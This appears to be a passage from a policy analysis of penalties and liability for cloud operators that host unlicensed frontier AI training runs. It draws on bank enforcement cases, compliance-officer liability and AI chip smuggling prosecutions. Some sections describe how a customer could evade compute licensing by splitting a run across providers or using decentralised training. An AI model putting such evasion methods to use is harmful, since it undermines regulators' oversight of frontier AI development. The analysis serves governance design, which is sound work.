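TD Bank Group (2024) promised to support customers "without interruption". It then cut its US assets by $48 billion, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. A bank's assets include its loans, so some would-be borrowers may have had to go elsewhere. American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD* reported that the bank's US business still earned $595 million in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, although it expected to spend $500 million on compliance that year.

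A cap would hurt a cloud provider more than a bank, because demand for AI computing is growing faster than demand for banking. Suppose a provider's AI business earns $10 billion a year and would otherwise grow by 40 percent a year. A two-year cap would cost its owners $4 billion in the first year and $9.6 billion in the second. Existing customers would keep their chips. The authority would have to set the cap in processing power, because a limit in megawatts would let the provider grow by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

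### Could a government shut down Amazon's cloud?

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These figures cover all cloud services, so the three companies' shares of AI training may differ.

On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Software that relied on the database could no longer find it, and other Amazon services failed in turn. Full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and the British tax authority's website. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change took down parts of Microsoft's cloud.

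If an authority ordered a shutdown of AWS, it would be causing a much longer outage on purpose. Amazon's managers know that no government is likely to do this. Let L be the loss from a shutdown and s the chance that the government would order one and stick to it after catching a violation. The F in the first section's refusal formula, which stood for the loss that punishment would bring, is then

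F = s × L

Take a giant that would lose $1 trillion but sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shutdown, and a small lessor that would lose $2 billion and sees an even chance:

| | Giant | Small lessor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a shutdown (L) | $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Chance that the government goes through with it (s) | 0.01% | 50% |
| Expected loss if caught (F) | $100 million | $1 billion |
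| Risk at which it refuses a customer worth $10 million | 10% | 1% |

The same law would make the small lessor turn away lawful customers while the giant accepted ten times the risk. A $5 billion fine that the giant considered 90 percent likely would deter it 45 times as strongly as the shutdown would.

#### Who already supervises the cloud

Financial regulators in Europe treat some cloud companies as suppliers that banks can't easily do without. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors designated 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes.

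A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can be charged up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day until it complies, for at most six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. The banks would then have to find another supplier, so regulators have good reason to avoid this step.

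Britain's rules for "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which companies the rules cover, and regulators can censure those companies publicly or restrict their services to financial firms, but can't fine them. After the AWS outage, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why the government had not yet designated Amazon under the rules.

Both systems aim to keep services running, so their regulators would probably object if a licensing authority wanted to close a provider's data centers, as British regulators did over HSBC. But they already have staff who know which services a bank can't lose, and they could tell the authority what it could safely switch off.

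### A ladder of sanctions

Banks have little need for the giant clusters that developers use to train frontier models, so an authority could suspend a cloud provider's permission to host such training without affecting databases, websites and payment systems. This should make cloud companies easier to punish than HSBC, which relied on dollar payments throughout its business.

The authority could start with sanctions it would find easy to use and move up if the operator didn't improve:

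| Sanction | Who bears most of the cost | Would a giant believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine tied to turnover | Shareholders | Yes |
| Outside monitor | Shareholders, and managers who lose time and control | Yes |
| Bar on new AI clusters | Shareholders, and developers waiting for capacity | Yes, as regulators have kept banks capped for years |
| Suspension of one site | The operator and that site's customers | Yes, if the site does nothing else |
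| Managed transfer of customers | The operator, and customers during the move | Only if somebody has prepared for it |
| Full revocation | Customers, staff and shareholders | Rarely, unless it covers only large AI clusters |

A fine of 1 percent of turnover would cost our $100 billion provider $1 billion. The fine would grow with the company, unlike SB 1047's fixed $50,000, and no customer would lose service. But a provider in a tight market might recover some of it by raising prices. The ZTE case also suggests that a company can pay a large fine without changing how it works.

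An outside monitor needs independent access to the facts to check whether a compute operator has changed. ZTE hid records from accountants it had hired itself. The monitor should therefore read the power meters and usage logs directly rather than depend on documents that managers select.

**A ban on new clusters** would apply the growth cap to compute. The American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* quotes the then head of the OCC as saying in 2023 that the agency would consider such limits when banks failed to fix known problems on time. An authority could do the same, and could also adopt the OCC's forced reductions. An operator with 100,000 AI chips would then have to switch off up to 7,000 of them after one missed deadline. In a shortage, developers would pay more for the remaining chips, so the cap should last only until a monitor confirms that the operator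 has fixed the problems.

Closing a single site, the 40,000-chip cluster from the first section, for 90 days would cost its operator $173 million in rent. Lawful customers would need time to move. New York's financial regulator gave BNP Paribas about six months' notice in 2014 before suspending some of its business lines from clearing dollar payments for a year. The AWS outage shows that a failure in one region can spread, so the authority should first confirm that other services don't rely on the site. If an unlicensed run is still going, the authority should stop that run at once and close the rest of the site later.

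**Managed transfer.** Moving customers to another provider is slow, and rivals may have no spare chips. Copying an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) over a 100-gigabit connection would take more than two years. It may be quicker to leave the machines where they are and put another company in charge of them, while the owner receives only a basic rent. Large American banks must already plan for their own orderly wind-down. An AI law could require operators to name a caretaker and test each year whether it can take over. For ordinary cloud customers, the EU's Data Act will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027, which will make leaving cheaper.

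An authority might be too ready to revoke a small lessor's permission to operate, since Megaspeed's landlords and suppliers dropped it without waiting for a conviction. Andersen won its appeal against conviction too late for the firm to benefit. Except in an emergency, the authority could put a caretaker in charge until appeals end, so that a mistaken decision doesn't destroy the business. A caretaker would also make the threat of revocation more credible against a very large operator, because its customers' work could continue.

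### The case against protecting the giants

Critics of the HSBC settlement would say that milder sanctions for very large firms amount to an exemption. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee quoted editorials that called the outcome "a dark day for the rule of law" and noted that HSBC's share price rose when the fine was announced. One analyst put the fine at about five weeks of the bank's income. If managers expect a fine their firm can afford, they may decide that careful checks aren't worth the cost.

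A softer rule for the largest operators could also make them bigger. Customers would prefer an operator that the government won't close, so smaller operators that face revocation would lose business. As the largest operators gained market share, closing one would become even harder.

TD's record partly supports the critics. Twelve years after the HSBC settlement, the OCC found that TD had repeatedly failed to correct its deficiencies in time. Past fines on other banks, including BNP's $8.9 billion, evidently hadn't persuaded it to do so. But TD may have doubted that anyone would catch it, in which case better inspections would have achieved more than a harsher penalty.

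The critics are right that revocation should remain possible for every operator. Keeping it only for small firms would punish them for being replaceable. It would be better to make the largest operators replaceable too, at least in AI training, although somebody would have to pay for the spare capacity. If regulators required rivals to keep 10,000 chips free to take over from a 100,000-chip operator, the idle chips would cost about $175 million a year at $2 an hour each. That is more than the rent from the shell company's entire training run. During a shortage, the reserve would also reduce the number of chips available to lawful developers every day, all year.

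## Personal liability of compliance officers and executives

A company can pay a large fine, or even lose access to its suppliers, without much loss to the people whose decisions caused the violation. ZTE, for example, promised to discipline a group of employees but still paid bonuses to all but one of them. Personal liability penalises the decision-makers themselves. Critics worry that it will mostly fall on compliance officers, who are easy to blame because compliance is their job, and that careful people will stop taking compliance jobs.

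### Why a company's fine may not reach the person who decides

Suppose the cloud provider is worth $50 billion and its sales director will earn a $100,000 bonus for signing the shell company. The provider would make $10 million from the deal but faces a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. That is an expected loss of $20 million, so it ought to refuse. The director owns $500,000 of the provider's shares, which would fall in value by about $10,000 if the loss occurred. At a 2 percent chance, the director's expected loss is $200, so the bonus is a strong incentive to sign a deal that is bad for shareholders.

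Making the director repay the bonus wouldn't solve this, because a director who repays it ends up no worse off than one who refused the customer. Refusing would be the better choice only if the director personally stood to lose more than $5 million ($100,000 ÷ 0.02). Few salaried managers could pay that, which is the main economic argument for career bans and prison.

This calculation leaves out the risk of dismissal. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had identified as responsible for financial misreporting, and found that 93 percent had lost their jobs by the time enforcement ended. But the sample includes only people the authorities had identified, and others may collect their bonuses and leave years before anyone investigates.

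A compliance officer usually gets no bonus for accepting a customer. If the officer could be punished for a mistake, refusing is safer for them, however small the risk. In this example, the provider's refusal threshold is 1 percent, while the officer's is close to zero. Personal liability for compliance staff could therefore cause more over-refusal than a fine on the company, even if nobody resigns.

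### Thomas Haider and the 49 outlets

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. Fraudsters told people, many of them elderly, that they had won a lottery and had to send money through MoneyGram to cover the taxes. Some of the outlets that paid out the money took part in the fraud.

Haider's Fraud Department proposed a policy for closing high-risk outlets, and he had a draft by March 2007. The Sales Department objected, and MoneyGram did not adopt the policy while he worked there. In April the Fraud Department gave him and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, these outlets accounted for about 58 percent of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. Four of the outlets, run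 by one man, had drawn 150 complaints.

Haider had the final say on closing outlets, but after Sales objected he left most of the 49 open. He had also set up the compliance programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't see the Fraud Department's figures.

MoneyGram forfeited $100 million in 2012 and admitted that it had wilfully failed to run an effective programme. In December 2014, FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider himself and asked a court to bar him from the financial industry. The law allowed $25,000 for each day of a deficient programme, or $4.75 million for the 190 days that FinCEN counted. It also allowed $25,000 for each of the more than 40 reports that FinCEN alleged were missing or late.

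In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), Haider, a former chief compliance officer, argued that the duty to have an anti-money-laundering programme applied only to financial institutions. A judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in January 2016, holding that the duty was covered by another section of the law, which allows penalties for any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates it. Crowell & Moring's *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016) reads the ruling as accepting that an officer can be liable for failing to prevent the firm's own wilful violations. The judge did not decide whether Haider was liable.

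The parties settled in May 2017, nine years after Haider left MoneyGram. He paid $250,000, accepted responsibility for the failures, and agreed not to do compliance work for any money transmitter for three years. The payment appeared to be FinCEN's largest penalty on an individual at the time, according to Crowell & Moring (2017).

Haider had the authority to act on the warnings his staff gave him, so he was not a powerless adviser ignored by his bosses, though compliance officers sometimes cite the case as a cautionary example for their profession. That he was the only defendant in the government's suit is harder to defend, because the Sales Department's objections helped keep the outlets open.

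### Binance

Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, personally decided to put growth before compliance. According to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), he told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". For years, customers could trade after giving only an email address, and Binance never filed a suspicious activity report. It made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between 2017 and 2022.

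In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. According to Reed Smith, Zhao resigned as chief executive, pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act and was fined $50 million. He served four months in prison in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump pardoned him in October 2025 and that the White House said he had been a target in the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Semafor's *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder* (2025) notes that the pardon followed extensive lobbying by Zhao and Binance, which had boosted the Trump family's crypto interests by billions of dollars.

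Zhao had already served his four-month sentence when he was pardoned, but the pardon may lead other executives to expect that wealth and political access will protect them from criminal penalties.

Binance's compliance chief, Samuel Lim, agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Lim had helped Binance keep lucrative American customers while knowing that serving them made it subject to US rules, according to the CFTC's *Binance Former Chief Compliance Officer, Samuel Lim, Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million* (2023). The CFTC's penalty for Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, was $150 million. The agency's enforcement director warned compliance chiefs against programmes that are "for show".

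The charge against Lim was the first the CFTC had brought against a compliance officer. Commissioner Pham (2023) supported it in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Chief Compliance Officer Liability* because of Lim's "egregious personal conduct". Pham, who had worked in compliance at Citi, told Compliance Week that regulators should reserve such charges for conduct of that kind. Under that test, compliance officers are liable for helping to evade the rules but not for making mistakes when they try to apply them.

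### Three ways to make a person answerable

#### The power to prevent a violation

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. Park asked his staff, who told him the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March 1972, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

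In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction over contaminated food. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the contamination or intended to break the law. An officer can argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

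The penalty can be much heavier than Park's $250 fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after eggs from their farms caused a salmonella outbreak.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from food and drug law, so Congress would have to extend it to AI licences. It fits a duty that somebody senior can always fulfil, such as ensuring that staff look up every licence number. It fits less well if a forged licence has deceived the whole company, since executives would have to argue in a criminal trial that they could not have detected the forgery.

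#### Reasonable steps

Britain's senior managers regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each firm gives the regulator a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

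This is a negligence standard, and the regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but replaced that rule in 2016 before it applied to anyone.

The TSB case gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" means. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. The regulator relied on a conduct rule closely related to the duty of responsibility, rather than on the duty itself. A cloud executive who accepted a reseller's word that it had checked its customers' licences might face the same criticism.

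#### Signing a certificate

A New York rule in force since 2017 requires banks and money transmitters licensed by the state to certify each year that their systems for detecting money laundering and blocking sanctioned payments meet the rule's standards. The board or a senior officer must sign, confirming that they have reviewed the necessary documents, that they have taken the steps needed to check the systems and that, to the best of their knowledge, the systems comply.

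Under the regulator's 2015 draft, an officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could face criminal penalties, possibly even for an honest mistake. The regulator removed this provision from the final version. An officer who reviews the evidence and makes an honest mistake should therefore be fairly safe, but one who knowingly signs a false certificate can still be punished under other laws.

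| | Who can be liable | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Park doctrine | An officer with the authority to prevent or correct the violation | None, unless the officer was powerless |
| Senior managers regime | The manager responsible for that part of the business | Failing to take reasonable steps |
| New York certification | The directors or officer who sign | In practice, knowing that the certificate is false, or signing without the required review |

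Annual certification would be too infrequent for AI training, because a 90-day run could start and finish between two signatures. It would work better if a named officer had to sign before each rental large enough for a run that needs a licence.

### SolarWinds and the danger of writing things down

Hackers broke into thousands of organisations' networks in 2020 by hiding malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a software company. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security.

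In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let some fraud claims proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). These claims concerned a statement about the company's security that Brown had allegedly helped to spread. According to Mondaq, the judge found the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown acted with a guilty state of mind. On 20 November 2025 the SEC announced in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was dropping the whole case for good "in the exercise of its discretion", so no court decided whether Brown had done anything wrong.

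American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the SEC would use honest internal assessments as evidence and discourage security chiefs from recording weaknesses. The surviving claims were narrower and concerned what Brown allegedly told the public. An AI law could make the same distinction by protecting an officer who writes that the licence checks are weak, but not one who then certifies that they are sound.

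### Charges against individuals in the AI chip trade

Prosecutors have so far charged individuals in the chip trade mainly with smuggling and fraud. In the biggest American case, a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, were charged in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. The contractor allegedly helped set up "dummy" servers for a government inspection after the real ones had gone to China (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

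On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that Shao used his companies "as a front".

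Other cases are under way in Singapore, Taiwan and California. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports an executive's plea. *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026) covers the Taiwanese case, and *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* (Law360) covers the Californian one.

| Who | Accusation | Latest reported status |
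|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun, Super Micro contractor | Brokering orders and hiding the diversion | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro co-founder | Conspiring to divert servers | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang, former sales manager in Taiwan | Conspiring to divert servers | At large |
| Shuwei Shao, owner of several companies | Hiding who the servers were for | At large |
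| Alan Wei, Aperia Group executive | Lying to obtain servers, and money laundering | Pleaded not guilty in Singapore in July 2026 |
| Nine people in Taiwan, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro | Illegally exporting servers | Charged in August 2026 |
| Owner of a Californian technology company | Helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million | Arrested and charged by October 2026 |

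Super Micro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme, and that it is cooperating with investigators.

Each of these accusations involves more than poor customer checks. Criminal law already covers people who deliberately help a smuggler, and would probably cover an employee who forged an AI licence. The cases don't address what should happen to an executive who saw warning signs and signed anyway.

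### What is known about the effects

The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the senior managers regime reported that about 95 percent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. The firms were answering their own supervisor, so they had a reason to be positive. In July 2025 the British government proposed easing the regime, partly by requiring a regulator's advance approval for fewer appointments, but it did not propose to end personal accountability.

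Surveys also show that compliance officers worry about liability. In Thomson Reuters' 2016 survey, about 60 percent of them expected their personal liability to increase over the next year. The survey can't show how many left the profession over liability, or whether they were better at the job than those who stayed.

Neither survey measures misconduct. Comparing the number of fines before and after the regime began wouldn't show whether it reduced misconduct, because regulators with new powers may also look harder for violations. A better test would compare misconduct at banks, which the regime covered from 2016, with misconduct at firms it covered from 2019, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Until there is good evidence of this kind, the case for personal liability rests mostly on the incentives it creates.

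### The officer who warns and the executive who overrules

Those incentives are a reason to put most of the liability on the executive who overrules a warning, since that person usually gains from the deal and has the power to stop it. But overruling should not be an offence in itself. If a compliance officer objects to 20 customers and only one turns out to be unlicensed, an executive who accepted the other 19 prevented them from being wrongly refused.

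A law could instead require the executive to sign each decision to overrule an objection and explain how the evidence resolves it. If the training run turned out to be unlicensed, an executive whose reasons were unreasonable when given would face a fine and a temporary ban. Only an executive who knew the run was unlicensed, or was wilfully blind to it, would face prison. The company should not be allowed to pay the fine. British financial rules already forbid firms from paying their employees' regulatory fines.

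The compliance officer would have to either certify that the checks were complete or object in writing. An officer who honestly did either after making the checks would not be liable, even if the customer had deceived everyone. This would remove the officer's reason to refuse every doubtful customer. The company would also gain less by hiring someone who never objects, because that officer would be liable for certifying checks that nobody had made.

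A documented objection should protect its author only if it meets several conditions:

- It identifies the customer and the facts that caused concern. A standard warning attached to every order would protect nobody.
- The officer sends it before the rental starts, or promptly after learning the facts.
- The officer uses any power to stop the rental. Haider could not have protected himself with a memo while leaving outlets open that he had the authority to close.
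- The officer takes no part in hiding the run, as Lim helped Binance hide its American customers.

The licensing authority should automatically receive a copy of any objection that an executive overrules, because the company could otherwise conceal it. Binance's staff, for example, discussed illegal conduct on apps set to delete their messages, according to the CFTC. The authority could use the objection to prove what the executive knew, since the protection belongs to the officer who wrote it, not the company.

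The officer would also need protection from dismissal, and perhaps a reward. The CFTC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The minimum reward on the $346 million penalty from the earlier examples would be almost $35 million, enough to tempt an officer to wait until the run had finished and the full penalty was due. An AI law should therefore offer rewards only for reports made while the authority can still stop the run.

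## One unlicensed training run under each set of rules

Whether an executive should overrule a warning about a customer depends on what the company could lose, which depends on the rule the legislature chose. The rules are easiest to compare when they all apply to the same rental.

The shell company tells the operator that it needs no licence because it will only run an existing model for paying users. It then trains a new model with more than 10^26 operations, which the law forbids without a licence. All the figures below are assumptions or follow from them:

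| Item | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Order | 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, for 90 days |
| Utilisation | 40 percent of peak speed |
| Total computation | About 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
| Price | $2 per chip-hour |
| Contract value | About $173 million |
| Operator's profit, at a 30 percent margin | About $52 million |
| Fine, at twice the contract value | About $346 million |
| Value of the operator's own permit to host large runs | $20 billion |

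Earlier examples assumed that the operator earns a profit of $10 million from this customer. At a 30 percent margin the profit is $50 million, so the operator will accept more risk to keep the customer.

The run's total computation is also closer to the licensing threshold than it looks. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. Scaled to this order, their estimate gives only about 0.8 × 10^26 operations, which would need no licence. Even with the faster chips assumed here, the run needs a licence only if utilisation exceeds 32 percent. The operator can't know the utilisation when it signs the contract. The law should therefore base the duty to check on the most the chips could do, about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and use the measured total to decide whether the customer broke the rule.

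The rental price is uncertain too. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some weaker models, and $5.45 for the newest group. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent by spring 2026.

### When the operator refuses

The refusal threshold is the profit divided by the possible loss:

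$52 million ÷ $346 million ≈ 15 percent

$52 million ÷ $20 billion ≈ 0.26 percent

An operator facing only the fine refuses the customer if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 15 percent. If it could lose its permit, it refuses when it thinks the chance is above 0.26 percent.

The rental price does not affect the 15 percent threshold, because a higher price raises the profit and the fine in the same proportion. The threshold is half the profit margin, so an operator with a 10 percent margin would refuse above 5 percent. The permit threshold does depend on the rental price, because the value of the permit is fixed in this example. At $1.60 an hour, it falls to 0.21 percent.

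A fine of this size can also be too small. An operator that knows the customer has no licence, but sees only a 10 percent chance of getting caught, expects to pay $35 million and earn $52 million, so it takes the order. Losing the permit would be a much stronger deterrent if the operator believed the threat, but it might doubt it because the United States lifted its ban on ZTE after 89 days. If the operator sees only a 1 percent chance that the authority would withdraw the permit after catching it, the expected loss from withdrawal is $200 million, which is less than the fine.

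#### What a safe harbour changes

Suppose that 30 percent of unchecked customers like this one would train without a licence, compared with 5 percent of those that pass a careful check. Suppose too that the authority discovers 60 percent of unlicensed runs. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule affects the decision:

| The operator's position | Chance of punishment | Facing the fine | Facing loss of the permit |
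|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, strict liability | 18% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Careful checks, strict liability | 3% | Serves | Refuses |
| Careful checks, and a defence that succeeds two times in three | 1% | Serves | Refuses |
| Careful checks, and a safe harbour that holds 19 times in 20 | 0.15% | Serves | Serves |

The fine alone gives the operator a good reason to check, because checking cuts its expected fine from $62 million to $10 million. But if its permit is also at stake, even a careful operator refuses the run unless it is confident that the safe harbour will protect it. In this example, the safe harbour would have to do so at least 91 percent of the time.

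The operator can afford thorough checks on such a large order. Heim and colleagues cite banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's owners. A $500,000 investigation would cost about 1 percent of the profit.

### Changing the facts

The table below applies five rules from the earlier sections. It uses the broad form of the adequate-procedures defence, under which a customer's unlicensed run makes the operator guilty unless the operator proves that its procedures were reasonable. The narrower British model would not apply, because nobody acting for the operator helped the customer. The notice system covers only official notices. The permit-check defence protects an operator that confirmed a licence or an official exemption before the rental.

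| What happened | Strict liability | Export knowledge standard | Adequate-procedures defence | Notice system | Permit-check defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator believed the lie | Liable | Not liable | Depends on its checks | Not liable | Liable if it confirmed nothing |
| It ignored two red flags | Liable | Probably liable | Probably liable | Not liable | Probably liable |
| The customer forged a confirmation | Liable | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable | Depends on whether the law required it to ask the authority |
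| The customer split the run among three providers | Depends on the wording | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| It became suspicious on day 30 and did nothing | Liable | Liable from day 30 | Probably liable | Not liable | Liable from day 30 |

The notice column assumes that no notice arrived. The shell company itself broke the law in every row, but it has dissolved.

#### Two ignored red flags

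Suppose the customer won't name its funders and orders a high-speed network connecting all 40,000 chips, although it claims it will only run an existing model. Heim and colleagues consider a large cluster with such a network a sign of large-scale training.

The network is the more damaging flag under the knowledge standard because it suggests training, while secret funding shows only that the customer is hiding something. An operator that noticed both and asked no questions has probably disregarded the facts consciously. It could reply that some customers pay for a fast network in case they need it later, but its defence would be stronger if it had asked.

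As in the Skansen case, written procedures won't help much if a manager overruled them. The manager might be personally liable too, as the US government alleged Thomas Haider was.

The permit-check defence fails if the operator never asked for an exemption certificate. If it had one, the flags would matter only if they amounted to knowledge that the certificate was wrong.

The notice system has no penalty for any of this. Cox received more than 160,000 private notices about piracy and still wasn't liable under US copyright law, so two unanswered questions would be weak grounds for liability.

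#### A forged confirmation

Now the customer claims to have a licence and sends the operator a convincing forged letter from the licensing authority. American employers may accept documents that reasonably appear genuine, and the same standard would protect the operator. If the law instead required the operator to contact the authority, an operator that relied on the letter alone would be liable for skipping a check that might take minutes.

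A better forger might impersonate a licensed company and deceive the authority as well. Only strict liability would then punish an operator that had done everything the law listed. Supporters of strict liability could answer that the operator would have a reason to invent better checks than the statute requires. The operator could also raise its price by about 6 percent of the contract value to cover a 3 percent chance of a $346 million fine. But honest customers would pay the surcharge too, and no reasonable surcharge would cover the loss of a $20 billion permit.

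#### A run split among three providers

The shell company could rent about 13,300 chips from each of three providers for the full 90 days. Each provider would host about 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the licensing line. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the splitting of bank deposits to avoid reports. Structuring deposits is a crime in the United States, and an AI law could also make it a crime to split training runs this way, though a penalty for the customer would not deter a company that plans to dissolve.

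*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how the sites could work together, with each training a complete copy of the model on part of the data and the copies being periodically combined. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods often reduce the communication by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its copies only once every 38 minutes.

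Those models did worse on benchmarks than models of similar size trained in the usual way. They were also far smaller than frontier models, so they don't show that the shell company could split its run without losing quality. But that evidence is from mid-2025, and the methods may have improved since.

Splitting the run would create unusual network traffic, because the three sites would have to keep exchanging updates, whereas an ordinary large run sends little data outside the cluster. If a trillion-parameter model took up 2 terabytes and the sites synchronised every 38 minutes, each site would send about 76 terabytes a day before compression. Providers already meter this traffic. But the customer could make it less conspicuous by compressing the updates or synchronising less often, and even a provider that noticed it couldn't tell how many chips were at the other end.

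A strict-liability law that punishes hosting "an unlicensed run" might apply to none of the three providers, because each could argue that it hosted only a third of the run. If the law covered "any part of" a run, all three would be liable. Each would earn about $17 million, so if the authority could fine each provider for the whole run, the refusal threshold would drop from 15 to 5 percent. Providers would then have more reason to refuse medium-sized customers, even though none of them could see the whole run.

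The November 2026 export rule treats linked data centers as one, and Morrison Foerster notes that digital links can count. But a customer that connects machines it rents from three rival suppliers probably does not make their data centers "linked", and each supplier would still be liable only if it had the required knowledge.

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of use as well as the total. This would catch a customer that rented all 40,000 chips from each provider in turn for 30 days, because each provider would see a frontier-scale cluster. It works less well when the customer splits the cluster across all three providers at once, because each sees only a third of it.

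The providers would then have to pool information. Competition law may prevent this, but Egan and Heim note that US antitrust agencies have accepted well-designed arrangements for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets firms identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Comparing names alone would not link three front companies with different names, so providers would also need to compare owners, payment accounts and the internet addresses that the machines contact.

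The authority could collect this information itself and avoid most of the antitrust problem. Suppose operators had to report every rental of 4,000 chips or more, a tenth of this order. The shell company would need at least 11 separate rentals to stay below the limit. A 90-day rental of 4,000 chips costs about $17 million, so few small customers would be affected. Operators should only have to report rentals of that size, because a duty to investigate might make them refuse small customers.

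*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports Mueller's more basic objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure. If decentralised training keeps improving, the authority might eventually have to look for thousands of small contributors instead of three large rentals. Kryś and colleagues answer that the new methods reduce communication but not the amount of computation. The shell company still needs 40,000 chips, and for now large data centers are the practical places to rent them.

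#### Suspicion on day 30

In the last variation, the operator's logs show on day 30 that the customer is training a model. The run has used about 4 × 10^25 operations and won't cross the licensing threshold until around day 72. If the law punished operators only for completed violations, this operator could wait another six weeks before acting. The export definition of knowledge avoids this problem because it includes awareness that something will probably happen. A permit-check law would need similar wording, so that an exemption certificate stopped protecting the operator once its logs contradicted the certificate.

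Stopping the run would also cost the operator about $35 million in profit over the remaining 60 days. Under the disclosure schedule proposed earlier, a report on day 30 would cost another $31 million. The operator would do better financially by staying silent unless it estimated the chance of discovery at above 19 percent.

If an early report brought immunity, the operator would lose only the $35 million and would report if it thought the chance of discovery was above 10 percent. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) proposed a "structured liability shield" of this kind for companies in the government's chip supply chain. It would let companies that reported potential problems keep civil immunity, but those that intentionally failed in their due diligence would remain liable. For compute, the shield should end soon after training first appears in the logs. Otherwise, an operator could collect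 rent until day 89 and then report.

### What the cases have in common and where they differ

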